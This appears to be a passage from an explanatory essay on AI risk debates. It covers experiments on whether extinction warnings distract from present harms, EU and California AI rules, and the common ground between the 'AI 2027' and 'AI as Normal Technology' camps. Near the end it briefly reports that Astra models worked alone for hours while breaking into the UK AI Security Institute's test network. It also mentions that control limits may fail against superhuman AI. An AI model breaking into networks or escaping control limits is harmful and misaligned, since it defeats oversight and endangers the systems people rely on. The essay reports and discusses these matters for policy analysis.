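The first test of capability was in the first experiment, and the others were in the second. Only the rise of 0.18 was statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing several hypotheses. The fall of 0.42 would have supported the charge of distraction, but it narrowly missed the usual cut-off and did not recur in the larger third experiment. In that experiment, all groups rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

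This is good evidence against the idea that a few alarming headlines make people stop caring about bias or misinformation. It doesn't show what years of such coverage would do, or whether lawmakers, funders or journalists neglect present harms. A person can rate two dangers highly without choosing between them, but a committee has limited time. If it has 20 days for hearings and spends five on superintelligence, only 15 are left for everything else, so its members could do less about unfair benefit systems while remaining just as worried about them.

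Freire and colleagues make a similar point about institutions, citing Domínguez Hernández and colleagues' argument that influential policy agendas can make documented harms less visible. To test this, researchers could record how legislatures, grant-makers and newspapers divided their time and money before and after warnings about extinction became common. They would need to look at totals as well as shares. If a parliament spent eight of its ten days of AI hearings on present harms one year, and 15 of 30 the next, the share would fall from 80% to 50% while the time spent on those harms nearly doubled.

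Rules for the most capable models are in force, while the EU's high-risk duties are not. This might seem to support the charge, but a wider effort to simplify EU law is another plausible cause of the delay. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) places the AI amendments in a programme of ten simplification packages, on subjects that include farming, chemicals and cars. Fear of superintelligence is unlikely to explain most of that programme.

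Talk of extinction may also be a poor way to win public support. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that it has not mobilised people in a sustained way, and that concern about AI rises when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. If they are right, people who fear a takeover have a practical reason to talk about present harms too.

### What the two camps agree on

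The two best-known camps in this debate, represented by *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology*, agree on more policy than their forecasts would suggest. In November 2025, members of both camps published a joint essay in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. The AI researcher Nicholas Carlini brought them together and wrote the first draft. Some of them had spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the near future and found none.

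They agree that nobody has solved the problem of making AI behave as people intend, so people should treat every system as possibly misaligned. They would not let current AI control critical systems such as nuclear weapons, data centres or government decision-making. They want developers to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors to test models during and after training, and governments to hire people who understand the technology. They also support stronger protection for whistleblowers.

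Both camps think a secret, rapid improvement in AI capabilities would be dangerous. SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring large developers to report on the risks of their internal use of AI. But those reports are exempt from California's public records law, whereas the joint essay recommends getting information about capabilities and safety incidents to the public quickly. SB 53 also requires developers to describe how they use outside assessors, but it does not require an independent audit.

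The main disagreement is about "strong AGI", which the essay defines roughly as AI that can do virtually everything the best people can, but faster and more cheaply. Both camps think AI would stop being a normal technology if companies built and deployed such a system within the next decade. *AI 2027* predicts that this will probably happen, because AI will take over AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor think developers would need slow feedback from the real world, and expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years.

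They disagree only partly about whether control would be enough. *AI 2027* accepts that limits on what AI systems can do will help with weaker systems, but expects those limits to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman.

The essay reports that since April 2025 Kokotajlo's median date for strong AGI had moved from 2028 to 2030, and those of his co-authors had moved from 2031 to 2033 for Thomas Larsen and to 2035 for Eli Lifland. These forecasts predate the AI results of 2026, so they do not show whether either camp has changed its view since then.

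Some of those results exceeded both camps' expectations. They had agreed that AI would probably still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. In May 2026, OpenAI's model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, although people had chosen the problem. In their joint essay, the two camps also expected that AI would be unable to work alone for long periods until there was strong AGI, but the Astra models worked alone for many hours when they broke into the UK AI Security Institute's test network.

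Narayanan and Kapoor could accept these results without changing their main view. They wrote in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that a breakthrough should not make anyone more sceptical of that view, because they expect AI's effects to be gradual even if its capabilities advance quickly. Evidence that organisations were rapidly handing important work over to AI would challenge their view more directly. They have also said their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI becomes able to improve itself repeatedly.
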